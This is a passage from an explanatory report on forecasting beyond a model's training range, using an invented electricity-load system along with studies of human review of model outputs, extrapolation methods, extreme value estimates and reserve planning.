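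In an online experiment reported in *Warnings and Endorsements*, DosSantos DiSorbo, Ferreira and colleagues compared each participant's prediction with the best one available. Participants who faced a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar cases were 143% to 176% further from that best prediction than participants who faced only one kind. People could therefore learn a suitable adjustment for either kind of case, but had trouble switching between the two.

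In a second experiment, a warning that the inputs were unusual reduced the distance from the best prediction by an average of 35%. A message that the inputs were normal reduced it by 28%, and the two messages together reduced it by 49%. If the proportions from the first experiment also hold in the second, an average distance of 10 in the groups with only one kind of case would correspond to 24 to 28 in the mixed group, and using both messages would reduce that to between 12 and 14. In a third experiment, the messages still worked for inputs only slightly outside the training range.

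In these experiments, a warning was a good guide to when people should adjust more. In operation, many alarms concern forecasts that would have been accurate. Suppose a dispatcher adds 4 GW after every alarm from the check that raises 20 alarms a year, two of them correct. If this removes 4 GW of error on each of the two bad days but adds 4 GW on each of the other 18, the total error rises by 64 GW over the year. The adjustments could still be worthwhile if shortages cost much more than surpluses.

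A general warning may also help. In three experiments in a medical setting, Vicente and Matute (2026, *Warning people about the risk of AI error*) found that warning people about AI errors made them less likely to adopt the AI's biases. But such a warning applies equally to every case, so reviewers cannot use it to identify which forecast needs the larger correction.

### Displayed confidence and accuracy

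Some tools display a score for each case instead of a warning. Park and colleagues (2021), in *Reliable and Trustworthy Machine Learning for Health Using Dataset Shift Detection*, converted a measure of how unfamiliar an input was into a confidence score. In their user study, the score helped participants act on results with high scores and disregard those with low ones. Such a score improves decisions only if unfamiliar inputs also tend to have larger errors, and that link is often weak.

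People who disregard a doubtful answer must also find a better one. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions on which an AI model had low confidence, 76 of which it got wrong. When people saw the model's two most likely answers, they became considerably more accurate on the questions it had right. They did not improve meaningfully on the questions it had wrong, where they adopted its wrong answer more often than not. The model's low confidence was a correct sign of where human judgement was most needed, but seeing its answers undermined that judgement.

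Several studies have tested whether people use a model more selectively when they know how good it is overall. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024), participants read transcripts from a game show and judged who was lying. When they did not know how poor an AI system was, its advice made them less accurate than they would have been alone. Their accuracy recovered once they learned how poor it was. But *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy* (He, Buijsman and Gadiraju, 2023) found that understanding a system's stated accuracy better did not necessarily lead people to rely on it more appropriately.

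Tse, Hanaki and Mao (2021), in *Beware of artificial intelligence's ability before you trust them*, ran a stock price forecasting experiment in which participants saw an algorithm's forecast before choosing their final one. They found no significant difference in average reliance between good and poor algorithms. Experienced participants relied less on the algorithm, whether it was good or poor.

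Even people who use overall accuracy well can learn little from it about a forecast outside the training range, because a model can have good average accuracy and still make a few very large errors.

In a randomised experiment by Hoong and co-authors, loan specialists made better decisions with coarse AI risk signals than with exact scores or no AI at all. A coarse signal also avoids false precision, but it can be just as wrong as the score behind it.

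### Child-welfare calls with faulty scores

In most laboratory studies, participants have little information about a case beyond the model's inputs. Call workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, had much more. They decide which reports of possible child neglect or abuse the county should investigate. In August 2016 the county introduced a model that summarises administrative records in a risk score from 1 to 20. If the model predicts a very high risk that a child will be placed outside the home, the tool labels the investigation mandatory, and a worker needs a supervisor's approval to decline it.

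After the launch, the county discovered that some database queries had wrongly returned zeros, so the model had calculated some scores from false inputs. A limit on each input would not have caught the fault, because zero is an ordinary value for a count of past events. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with what workers had seen and decided, using data on 11,802 reports.

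Workers investigated 66% of all cases labelled mandatory, but only 57% of those that should not have had the label. They compensated more clearly for scores that were too low. Among cases with displayed scores between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher, compared with around 30% of the others. They were about equally likely to investigate cases that should have been labelled mandatory whatever score the screen showed, even if it was more than 12 points too low.

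The investigations suggest that these were good decisions. Among investigated cases with displayed scores between 11 and 15, the county provided services in more than half of those with an underestimated score, compared with 15% of the others. This comparison includes only investigated cases, so it cannot show how many at-risk children the workers missed.

Workers could have made these decisions without noticing that a score was wrong. They had spoken to the caller and could look up the correct records, so they might have made the same choice without any score. The study was retrospective, and many of the score errors were small. It shows that people with good information of their own can limit the damage from a faulty model, but not that they can detect the fault.

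De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several reasons for the workers' success. Besides having the call and the records, workers had time to examine the details and had made these decisions before the tool existed. Workers hired later would not have that experience. The tool also displayed only a score, not its inputs. Seeing the inputs might have exposed the false zeros, but might also have persuaded workers to trust the summary and stop consulting the original records.

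### Adjustments to company demand forecasts

Planners in many companies routinely change computer forecasts. In *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009) studied supply-chain companies where planners adjust a computer's demand forecasts, in principle to allow for exceptional circumstances such as a promotion. Upward adjustments were much less likely than downward ones to improve accuracy, and were more often in the wrong direction. Fildes and colleagues attribute this to a general bias towards optimism.

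Suppose the system forecasts $f$, a planner adds $a$, and demand turns out to be $y$. The adjustment reduces the absolute error only if it has the same sign as $y - f$ and is less than twice as large. For example, if the system forecasts 100 units and customers buy 105, an increase of less than 10 improves the forecast, and an increase of 20 makes it worse. If customers buy 150, any increase of less than 100 helps. A planner therefore needs little more than the right direction to improve a forecast that is badly wrong, but can easily worsen one that is nearly right, even with a well-informed adjustment.

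During Winter Storm Elliott, PJM staff lowered a demand forecast for 24 December that was already too low. The optimism that Fildes and colleagues describe may not apply to grid operators, because a planner who hopes for high sales has a reason to adjust upwards, whereas a dispatcher who raises a demand forecast does so out of caution.

### What reviewers need

Independent information is valuable because it makes the reviewer's errors different from the model's. Suppose the model and the reviewer each have a typical error of 5 GW, and the final forecast is the average of the two. If $\rho$ is the correlation between their errors, the typical error of the average is

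$$5\sqrt{\frac{1+\rho}{2}} \text{ GW}.$$

If the model's forecast and a reviewer's estimate each have a typical error of 5 GW, their average has a typical error of 3.5 GW when the errors are unrelated. If both use the same weather forecast and their errors have a correlation of 0.9, the figure is 4.9 GW, so the review barely improves the forecast. A second weather vendor, reports from local utilities or load records from a colder region would help more than a closer look at the model's inputs. Asking reviewers for their own estimate before they see the model's, as Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest, also helps keep the two independent.

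Reviewers also need time. De-Arteaga and colleagues summarise earlier research which found that time pressure and complex tasks make people more likely to over-rely on automated advice. An hour-long review is practical for 20 alarms a year, but not for a hospital that receives 24 false alerts for every true one. A very accurate model can also weaken review. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* sets out a formal model in which better AI gives people less reason to make an effort, so the combined performance of person and AI can fall. If 999 of every 1,000 forecasts are fine, careful checking almost never changes anything, and attention is likely to drift. Reviewing only flagged forecasts makes each check more likely to matter.

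A reviewer must also have the authority to override the model. In Allegheny County, workers declined about a third of the investigations labelled mandatory, although each refusal required a supervisor's approval. But unrestricted authority can make forecasts worse, as it did when people changed the model's predictions for ordinary apartments. An organisation could let staff change flagged forecasts freely and ask them to justify changes to the rest.

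Without feedback, reviewers cannot tell whether their overrides help. Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, found that people who receive little feedback judge a model by how often it agrees with them. Outside the training range this is a poor test, because a model that returns an ordinary figure for an extraordinary day will agree with anyone who expects an ordinary day. A better record keeps the original forecast $f$, the adjusted forecast $a$ and the outcome $y$, and calculates the gain from each override as

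$$|y - f| - |y - a|.$$

Analysts should keep separate averages for flagged and ordinary cases and for upward and downward adjustments, since a good overall average can hide one kind of adjustment that does harm. In some fields the records will be incomplete because, for example, when a call worker declines an investigation, the county may never learn what the investigation would have found.

Severe failures are also rare. An operator with two a year would need a decade to collect 20 cases, and by then many of the staff would have left. Staff could get feedback sooner by replaying past freezes using only the information available at the time. These exercises need to include mild days and false alarms too, or they will reward staff who always raise the forecast.

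## Models and fallback rules for conditions not seen before

A dispatcher who rejects a forecast still needs a figure for scheduling power plants. Outside the training range, any figure depends on an assumption about how the inputs relate to the outcome there. *Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical Inference* (Pfister and Bühlmann, 2024) sorts these assumptions into three groups. Parametric assumptions apply one formula everywhere, such as a straight line. Functional assumptions carry over only a property, for example that load keeps rising as it gets colder. Mechanistic assumptions use knowledge of the process, such as a physical law.

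### How slopes limit the error

King and Zeng's limit on how far two models can differ also applies to the gap between a model and the truth, once it includes the model's error at the nearest training case. Let $f$ be the true relation, $\hat f$ the model, $x$ the new case, $x_0$ the nearest training case and $d$ the distance between them. The error at $x$ cannot exceed the change in the truth from $x_0$ to $x$, plus the model's error at $x_0$, plus the change in the model:

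$$|f(x) - \hat f(x)| \le |f(x) - f(x_0)| + |f(x_0) - \hat f(x_0)| + |\hat f(x_0) - \hat f(x)|.$$

If $e_0$ is the error at $x_0$, and $L_f$ and $L_{\hat f}$ are the steepest slopes of truth and model between the two points, then

$$|f(x) - \hat f(x)| \le e_0 + d\,(L_f + L_{\hat f}).$$

In the invented power system, a day at −20 °C is 10 °C from the nearest training case. The tree forecasts 44.4 GW at −10 °C, where the load is 45 GW, so $e_0$ is 0.6 GW. Below −10 °C, the tree's forecast stays constant while the true load rises by 1.1 GW for each degree the temperature falls. The limit on the error is 0.6 + 10 × 1.1 = 11.6 GW, which equals the tree's actual error. The heating-degree line's error is well below its own limit because the limit allows for the line and the load to diverge, but they rise together.

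More data from the same range can reduce $e_0$ but not the second term. Adcock and colleagues point out that such limits are informative only for small shifts, and that models often do much better than the limits imply. In one of their experiments, a network learned a formula for the weight of an aircraft wing. As they added training data, its error outside the training range kept falling, though more slowly than its error inside that range.

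Nobody has measured $L_f$ outside the data, which is the harder problem. Pfister and Bühlmann assume that the relation is never steeper outside the range than inside it. In the training data, load rises by between 0 and 0.6 GW for each degree of cold, so under this assumption it should be between 45 and 51 GW at −20 °C. The true load is 56 GW, because the backup heaters make load rise faster outside the range than it does anywhere inside it.

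The same assumption can apply to curvature instead of slope. Suppose ordinary heating comes on gradually, so that the slope changes from 0 to 0.6 GW/°C over 4 °C. The slope can then steepen by up to 0.15 GW/°C for each further degree of cooling, and the upper limit at −20 °C becomes 45 + 6 + 0.15 × 10²/2 = 58.5 GW. The lower limit is 51 GW, because the slope in the training data never decreases as it gets colder. This range includes the true load, but the analyst has no basis in the training data for preferring it to the narrower one.

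An analyst who knows only that load keeps rising as temperature falls cannot put a limit on the forecast error at temperatures below the training range. Shen and Meinshausen (2023) show in *Engression* that two increasing functions can agree everywhere inside the range and differ by any amount outside it.

### Continuing the last slope

Several common techniques let a flexible model continue a slope beyond its training data. Differencing, which trains the model on changes from one day to the next, assumes that a given drop in temperature has the same effect whatever the starting temperature. Detrending subtracts a fitted trend, trains the model on what remains and adds the trend back. In the invented system, subtracting the heating-degree line leaves nothing to model, so even a tree forecasts 51 GW at −20 °C.

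Detrending over time works the same way. If demand has grown by 0.8 GW a year, the model adds 0.8 GW for next year, whereas a tree model without detrending would repeat last year's level. If growth has stopped, the detrended forecast is 0.8 GW too high next year and 1.6 GW too high the year after.

Analysts can also fit a line instead of an average in each leaf of a tree. In the coldest leaf, from −10 to −8 °C, the line rises by 0.6 GW per degree of cooling and reaches 51 GW at −20 °C. A slope fitted to noisy data over such a short range is unreliable. Suppose the leaf holds 30 days and load varies around its expected value with a standard deviation of 1 GW. The slope then has a standard error of about 0.32 GW per degree, and the forecast at −20 °C, which is 11 °C from the middle of the leaf, has a standard error of 3.5 GW. If a heating-degree line is fitted to the whole archive, with days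 equally dense throughout, the standard error of the forecast is only 0.14 GW. The line in the narrow leaf can capture a change in slope near the edge of the data, but its forecasts are much noisier.

All these techniques miss the backup heaters, because the slope changes exactly where the data end.

### Physical equations and simulated extremes

An equation for the process can predict such a change. Suppose homes lose another 1.1 GW of heat for each degree of cold, and heat pumps deliver 1.83 units of heat per unit of electricity. Each degree then adds 1.1/1.83 = 0.6 GW of load. If the pumps reach full output at −10 °C, resistance heaters, which deliver one unit of heat per unit of electricity, supply the rest. Each further degree then adds 1.1 GW, and the forecast for −20 °C is 30 + 15 + 11 = 56 GW. The analyst can calculate this from the pumps' rated output without a record of a colder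 day.

The forecast's accuracy depends on the numbers in the equation. If the pumps actually reach full output at −13 °C, the load at −20 °C is 54.5 GW and the forecast is 1.5 GW too high. Heat pumps also become less efficient as it gets colder, so an equation that assumes constant efficiency would tend to underestimate the load.

In practice, analysts combine equations with parts fitted to data. *A Model-Agnostic Correction Framework for Short-Term Building Load Forecasting* (Zhou, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) mentions two such hybrids for buildings: neural networks constrained to be physically consistent, and models that treat a building's walls as electrical resistors and its stored heat as charge in a capacitor. In a load model, the fitted part might cover office hours and holidays. If that part also takes temperature as an input, it too has to extrapolate in a freeze, and its error carries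 into the forecast.

Forecasters can also run the equations for temperatures that have never occurred and add the results to the training data. Zhang and colleagues suggested training AI weather models on simulated extremes, and the cyclone experiments showed that strong storms from another ocean can make up for missing local ones. Simulated cases are less trustworthy than those real storms because the relation in them comes from the simulator's assumptions. If the simulator leaves out the backup heaters, it gives 51 GW for −20 °C, and a tree trained on its output will forecast the same.

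Simulated cases in the training data can also hide unfamiliar inputs from the checks meant to detect them. If the data include simulated days at −20 °C, a distance check finds a close neighbour for a real day at that temperature and raises no alarm. Analysts should therefore compare new inputs only with real cases in these checks.

### Learning from the scatter of outcomes

Shen and Meinshausen's method, engression, uses the spread of recorded outcomes to estimate the unseen part of a curve. Most regression models assume $Y = g(X) + \eta$, where the noise $\eta$ is added to the outcome. Engression is designed for $Y = g(X + \eta)$, where the noise is added to the input.

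Suppose a load model uses the temperature at an airport, while homes may be up to 4 °C colder or warmer. When the airport temperature is −10 °C, homes are between −14 and −6 °C. The load is 45 GW if homes are also at −10 °C, 49.4 GW (4.4 GW more) if they are at −14 °C, and 42.6 GW (2.4 GW less) if they are at −6 °C. This uneven spread shows that load rises faster as temperatures fall in severe cold, even though the airport temperature was never below −10 °C.

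A model of average load alone would lose most of this information. Engression therefore trains a network to generate the whole distribution of outcomes from the inputs $X$ and a random number $\varepsilon$. Training minimises

$$E\,|Y - g(X, \varepsilon)| - \tfrac{1}{2}\,E\,|g(X, \varepsilon) - g(X, \varepsilon')|,$$

where $\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon'$ are two separate random draws. The first term penalises generated values far from the actual outcome, and the second prevents them from collapsing to a single value.

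Shen and Meinshausen prove that if the noise has no upper limit and $g$ always rises or always falls, the distributions inside the training range determine those outside it. It can be enough for $g$ to follow one direction near the edge of the data, which matters for load because load may rise in both cold and hot weather. If the noise is limited, the data provide information only over a limited range. In the airport example, that range extends down to −14 °C, so it doesn't include −20 °C.

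They also tried the method on air pollution measurements, training it to predict nitrogen oxides from the lowest quarter of hydrocarbon readings and testing it on higher readings. Its predictions stayed accurate for some distance beyond the training range, then drifted moderately. Ordinary regression with the same networks gave widely scattered predictions immediately outside that range, and the scatter grew with the number of layers.

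If the noise is actually added to the outcome, the scatter contains no information about the curve elsewhere. Shen and Meinshausen show for quadratic models that engression then falls back to a straight line. Lopsided scatter with some other cause would be more dangerous. If factories sometimes run extra shifts in January, for example, the high loads on those days could cause engression to fit too steep a response to cold.

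### Extreme value methods

*Extreme value theory* describes how often rare values should occur, based on moderately rare ones. For many distributions, the values above a high threshold $u$ approximately follow one family of curves, the generalised Pareto distribution. Engelke and colleagues give the resulting formula for a quantile with probability $\tau$ above that threshold:

$$Q(\tau) \approx u + \frac{\sigma}{\gamma}\left[\left(\frac{1-\tau_0}{1-\tau}\right)^{\gamma} - 1\right],$$

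where $\tau_0$ is the share of values below $u$, $\sigma$ sets the scale and $\gamma$ the heaviness of the tail.

Suppose that in 50 of 1,000 past forecasts, load exceeded the forecast by more than 3 GW, and that the fitted values are $\sigma = 1$ GW and $\gamma = 0.1$. The 99.9th percentile of the error is then 3 + (50^0.1 − 1)/0.1 = 7.8 GW, which may well be larger than any error on record. This estimate depends heavily on $\gamma$. It falls to 6.2 GW if $\gamma$ is −0.1 and rises to 10.4 GW if $\gamma$ is 0.3, and both values of $\gamma$ are plausible with only 50 large errors.

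Ordinary conformal prediction needs at least 999 past errors to give a finite limit at this level. Engelke and colleagues describe a version that uses the tail formula instead. Under certain assumptions, its coverage approaches the correct value as the data grow.

Some extreme value methods are also designed for extreme inputs. One, called *progression*, converts temperature and load to a common scale on which each value reflects its rarity. On this scale, the typical load in the extreme range is often close to a linear function of temperature. The relative error is controlled only up to a distance beyond the observed data that depends on the number of observations.

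The methods that Engelke and colleagues review assume that future extremes come from the same distribution as the training data. A one-in-50-year cold day satisfies this assumption if the climate and the homes have stayed the same. If half the homes have since switched to heat pumps, the tail estimated from the old data no longer applies. Even without such a change, data from moderately cold days contain no information about a device that switches on only below −10 °C.

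### A test on electricity prices and promotions

Few studies report separately how forecasters perform when an input exceeds its training range. An exception is the evaluation of a neural network called SLiDE by Pütz, Glavas and colleagues (2026), in *SLiDE*. The network summarises a series in a list of numbers $z$, its hidden state, and updates it at every step:

$$z_h = W z_{h-1} + p(u_h).$$

Here $u_h$ contains the inputs known in advance, such as tomorrow's wind forecast. $W$ is a fixed matrix, and $p$ is a small neural network. Another small network turns $z_h$ into the forecast. The design assumes that the hidden state evolves linearly and that an input has the same effect on it whatever the current state. Because $p$ is itself a neural network, the design doesn't determine how the model responds to record wind, so the design's value in such conditions has to be tested.

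In the German electricity price data, at least one input was outside its training range on 93 of 437 test days. In sales data from Favorita, a grocery chain, the number of promoted items exceeded the training range in 60 of 1,579 test cases. The table shows errors for SLiDE and six of the nine models that Pütz and colleagues compared it with. Price errors are mean squared errors on a standardised scale, and sales errors are root-mean-square errors of logarithms.

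| Model | Prices, in range | Prices, out of range | Sales, in range | Sales, out of range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLiDE | 0.156 | 0.278 | 0.406 | 0.670 |
| GCGNet | 0.166 | 0.356 | 0.424 | 1.252 |
| TimeXer | 0.166 | 0.384 | 0.415 | 1.116 |
| TiDE | 0.172 | 0.400 | 0.405 | 0.761 |
| TSMixer | 0.165 | 0.418 | 0.400 | 0.805 |
| CT-Subnet | 0.192 | 0.452 | 0.410 | 0.752 |
| DLinear | 0.188 | 0.471 | 0.427 | 1.237 |

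On out-of-range data, SLiDE's error was 22% lower than the next best model's for prices and 11% lower for sales. On in-range data, its error was 5% lower for prices but slightly higher than TSMixer's for sales, so a developer who looked only at in-range sales would have chosen TSMixer. Doing well on one kind of unfamiliar input did not guarantee doing well on the other. GCGNet came second on out-of-range prices but ninth of ten on out-of-range sales.

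SLiDE reduced the extra error outside the training range but did not eliminate it. Its squared error for prices was still 78% higher out of range than in range, although very windy days may be harder for any model to forecast. A logarithmic error of 0.67 means sales forecasts were typically wrong by a factor of almost two. The evidence is also limited, because neighbouring days resemble each other and the other four electricity markets had between 0 and 18 out-of-range days each.

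To find out whether the linear update mattered, Pütz and colleagues replaced it with a more flexible, nonlinear one and tested both versions on a simulated vibrating system. When the driving force was of the same kind as in training, the nonlinear version had an average error of 0.035, against 0.085 for the original. When the force was of a new kind, the nonlinear version's error was 0.741, 2.5 times the original's 0.296.

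### When similar past cases mislead

A model may also forecast badly because it has learned little from a rare situation that is in the archive. Zhou and colleagues try to correct this by *retrieval*, a modern form of similar-day lookup. Their system finds the 10 to 30 past cases with the most similar recent load and weather forecast, averages what happened next in each, and mixes the result with the original forecast:

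$$\hat{y} = (1-\alpha)\,\hat{y}_{\text{model}} + \alpha\,\hat{y}_{\text{retrieved}}.$$

The analyst chooses the weight $\alpha$ on validation data.

Zhou and colleagues tested this on 31 buildings with eight forecasting models, up to 18 hours ahead. Retrieval reduced the error in 90 of 96 comparisons, each covering one model, dataset and error measure. On average, the mean squared error fell by about 34% for simulated buildings and by 8% and 5% for real ones on two university campuses. Recorded patterns in real buildings repeat less exactly, which probably explains the smaller gain.

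Retrieval raised the squared error of 18-hour forecasts for one campus building by 16%. In August 2019 the building's load suddenly fell from over 150 kWh to below 20 kWh and stayed there for days. Zhou and colleagues afterwards picked two forecasts from this period to explain the failure.

| Average over 18 hours | At the drop | Three days later |
|---|---|---|
| Original forecast (kWh) | 54.6 | 17.2 |
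| Retrieved cases (kWh) | 150.1 | 87.0 |
| Combined forecast (kWh) | 102.3 | 52.1 |
| Actual load (kWh) | 17.6 | 17.8 |
| Squared error before retrieval | 1,456 | 0.96 |
| Squared error after retrieval | 7,334 | 1,182 |

In the later case, the original forecast was almost perfect, but retrieval tripled it. The retrieved cases had similarity scores of 0.98 for load and 0.99 for weather, where 1 is a perfect match. The load score compares the pattern of several rescaled features, such as trend and variability, so a high score does not ensure similar load levels. Validation could not reveal the problem either, because the lowest load in the validation data was about 79 kWh. The weight of 0.5 was reasonable for the conditions the researchers had tested.

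Zhou and colleagues propose checking that retrieved cases have a similar load level, and giving them less weight when they contradict the original forecast. The level check is safer. In one of their successful examples, the original forecast was too low and the retrieved cases were too high, and combining them cut the squared error from 81 to 19. Giving the retrieved cases less weight because they contradicted the forecast would have lost that gain.

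### Comparing models and switching between them

When two models extrapolate differently, a large gap between their forecasts can warn that conditions are outside the training range. In the invented system, the tree and the heating-degree line differ by at most about 0.6 GW in the coldest part of the training range, but by 6.6 GW at −20 °C. An alarm set to go off when they differ by more than 1 GW would do so on any day colder than about −10.7 °C.

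Whether disagreement between two models warns of conditions outside the training data depends on which models are compared. At −20 °C, where the true load is 56 GW, the straight line in temperature forecasts 45.5 GW, only 1.1 GW more than the tree, although both are over 10 GW too low. At −10 °C, within the training data, the same two models differ by 2.4 GW, so a forecaster who relied on the gap between them would conclude that the colder day is the safer one. The gap between two models also doesn't show how large the error may be, since both can be wrong in the same direction, as the tree and the heating-degree line are when they forecast less than the true load at −20 °C.

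After an alarm, the operator can switch to a simpler model that continues a known pattern. In the example, replacing the tree with the heating-degree line cuts the error from 11.6 to 5 GW. The operator can avoid a jump in the forecast at the threshold by gradually shifting weight to the simpler model as inputs move further from the training data.

Simplicity alone does not make a fallback model reliable in conditions it has not seen. In tests by Pütz and colleagues, the simple linear model DLinear ranked eighth of ten on out-of-range cases for both prices and sales. The fallback's form needs to fit the system, and its developer should test it on extreme cases withheld from training.

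When a relationship could plausibly continue in several ways beyond the data, operators can work through each as a scenario. The table gives the invented system's load under three assumptions about heaters below −10 °C, and for temperatures 2 °C above and below the weather forecast.

| Assumption below −10 °C | −18 °C | −20 °C | −22 °C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heaters have reached full output | 45.0 GW | 45.0 GW | 45.0 GW |
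| Ordinary heating continues | 49.8 GW | 51.0 GW | 52.2 GW |
| Backup heaters switch on | 53.8 GW | 56.0 GW | 58.2 GW |

Here, uncertainty about heaters affects the load forecast more than uncertainty about the weather. At −20 °C, forecasts based on the different heater assumptions differ by 11 GW, while a temperature error of 2 °C changes the forecast load by at most 2.2 GW. A survey of heating systems would therefore help this operator more than a better temperature forecast.

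### How much reserve to hold

As in the earlier scheduling example, adding capacity pays until its expected cost equals its expected saving. Suppose a gigawatt of surplus costs 1 unit and a gigawatt of shortage 49. If $F(q)$ is the probability that load is at most $q$, the two are equal when

$$F(q) = 49\,\big(1 - F(q)\big), \quad \text{so} \quad F(q) = \frac{49}{50} = 98\%.$$

The operator should schedule up to the 98th percentile of possible load. A quantile model trained for 98% aims at the same figure.

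A quantile forest cannot supply this percentile in a record freeze. It estimates the probability that load is at most $y$ by giving each training outcome $y_i$ a weight $w_i(x)$ and adding up the weights of those no higher than $y$:

$$\hat F(y \mid x) = \sum_i w_i(x)\,\mathbf{1}\{y_i \le y\}, \qquad w_i(x) \ge 0, \quad \sum_i w_i(x) = 1.$$

When $y$ equals the largest outcome in the training data, every term counts and the sum is 1, so every percentile is at or below that outcome. In the invented system, this limit is 45 GW. At −20 °C, the forest puts the 98th percentile just below the limit, about 11 GW short of the true load. Planning for a higher percentile because shortages cost more would not help, since even the 99.9th is below 45 GW. Shen and Meinshausen note that staying within recorded outcomes can be desirable in some applications, presumably including those where equipment physically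 caps the outcome.

One remedy is to start from a forecast that can exceed the record and add a reserve that grows with distance from the data:

$$R = q_{98} + s\,d,$$

where $q_{98}$ is the 98th percentile of the model's past errors, $d$ the distance beyond the training range and $s$ the amount by which the true slope might exceed the model's. Take the heating-degree line's 51 GW, with $q_{98}$ = 1.5 GW and $s$ = 0.5 GW per degree. At −20 °C the reserve is 6.5 GW and the total 57.5 GW, enough for the backup heaters. The past errors determine $q_{98}$, but $s$ has to come from outside the archive, for example from a colder region with similar homes.

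The additional 5 GW is worthwhile if the chance that the backup heaters switch on is above about 3%. If they stay off, the extra reserve costs 5 units. If they switch on, a schedule of 52.5 GW is 3.5 GW short, at a cost of 171.5 units, whereas the larger schedule leaves a surplus of 1.5 GW. An operator with these costs only has to judge whether the chance is clearly above 3%, which doesn't require a precise probability.

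The reserve also has to cover power plants that fail. Severe cold can raise load and plant failures at once, as it did during Winter Storm Elliott, so the operator needs the 98th percentile of load and lost generation combined rather than a separate percentile for each.

Load data from the first day of a freeze also make the second day easier to forecast. If load reaches 56 GW at −20 °C, the slope since −10 °C has averaged 1.1 GW per degree, so load at −18 °C should be 53.8 GW. If an unrelated cause had moved the first day's load by 1.5 GW, that forecast would be wrong by only 1.2 GW. A Kalman filter can make this correction automatically if its inputs include heating degrees, and the operator can then reduce the reserve held for the assumed slope.
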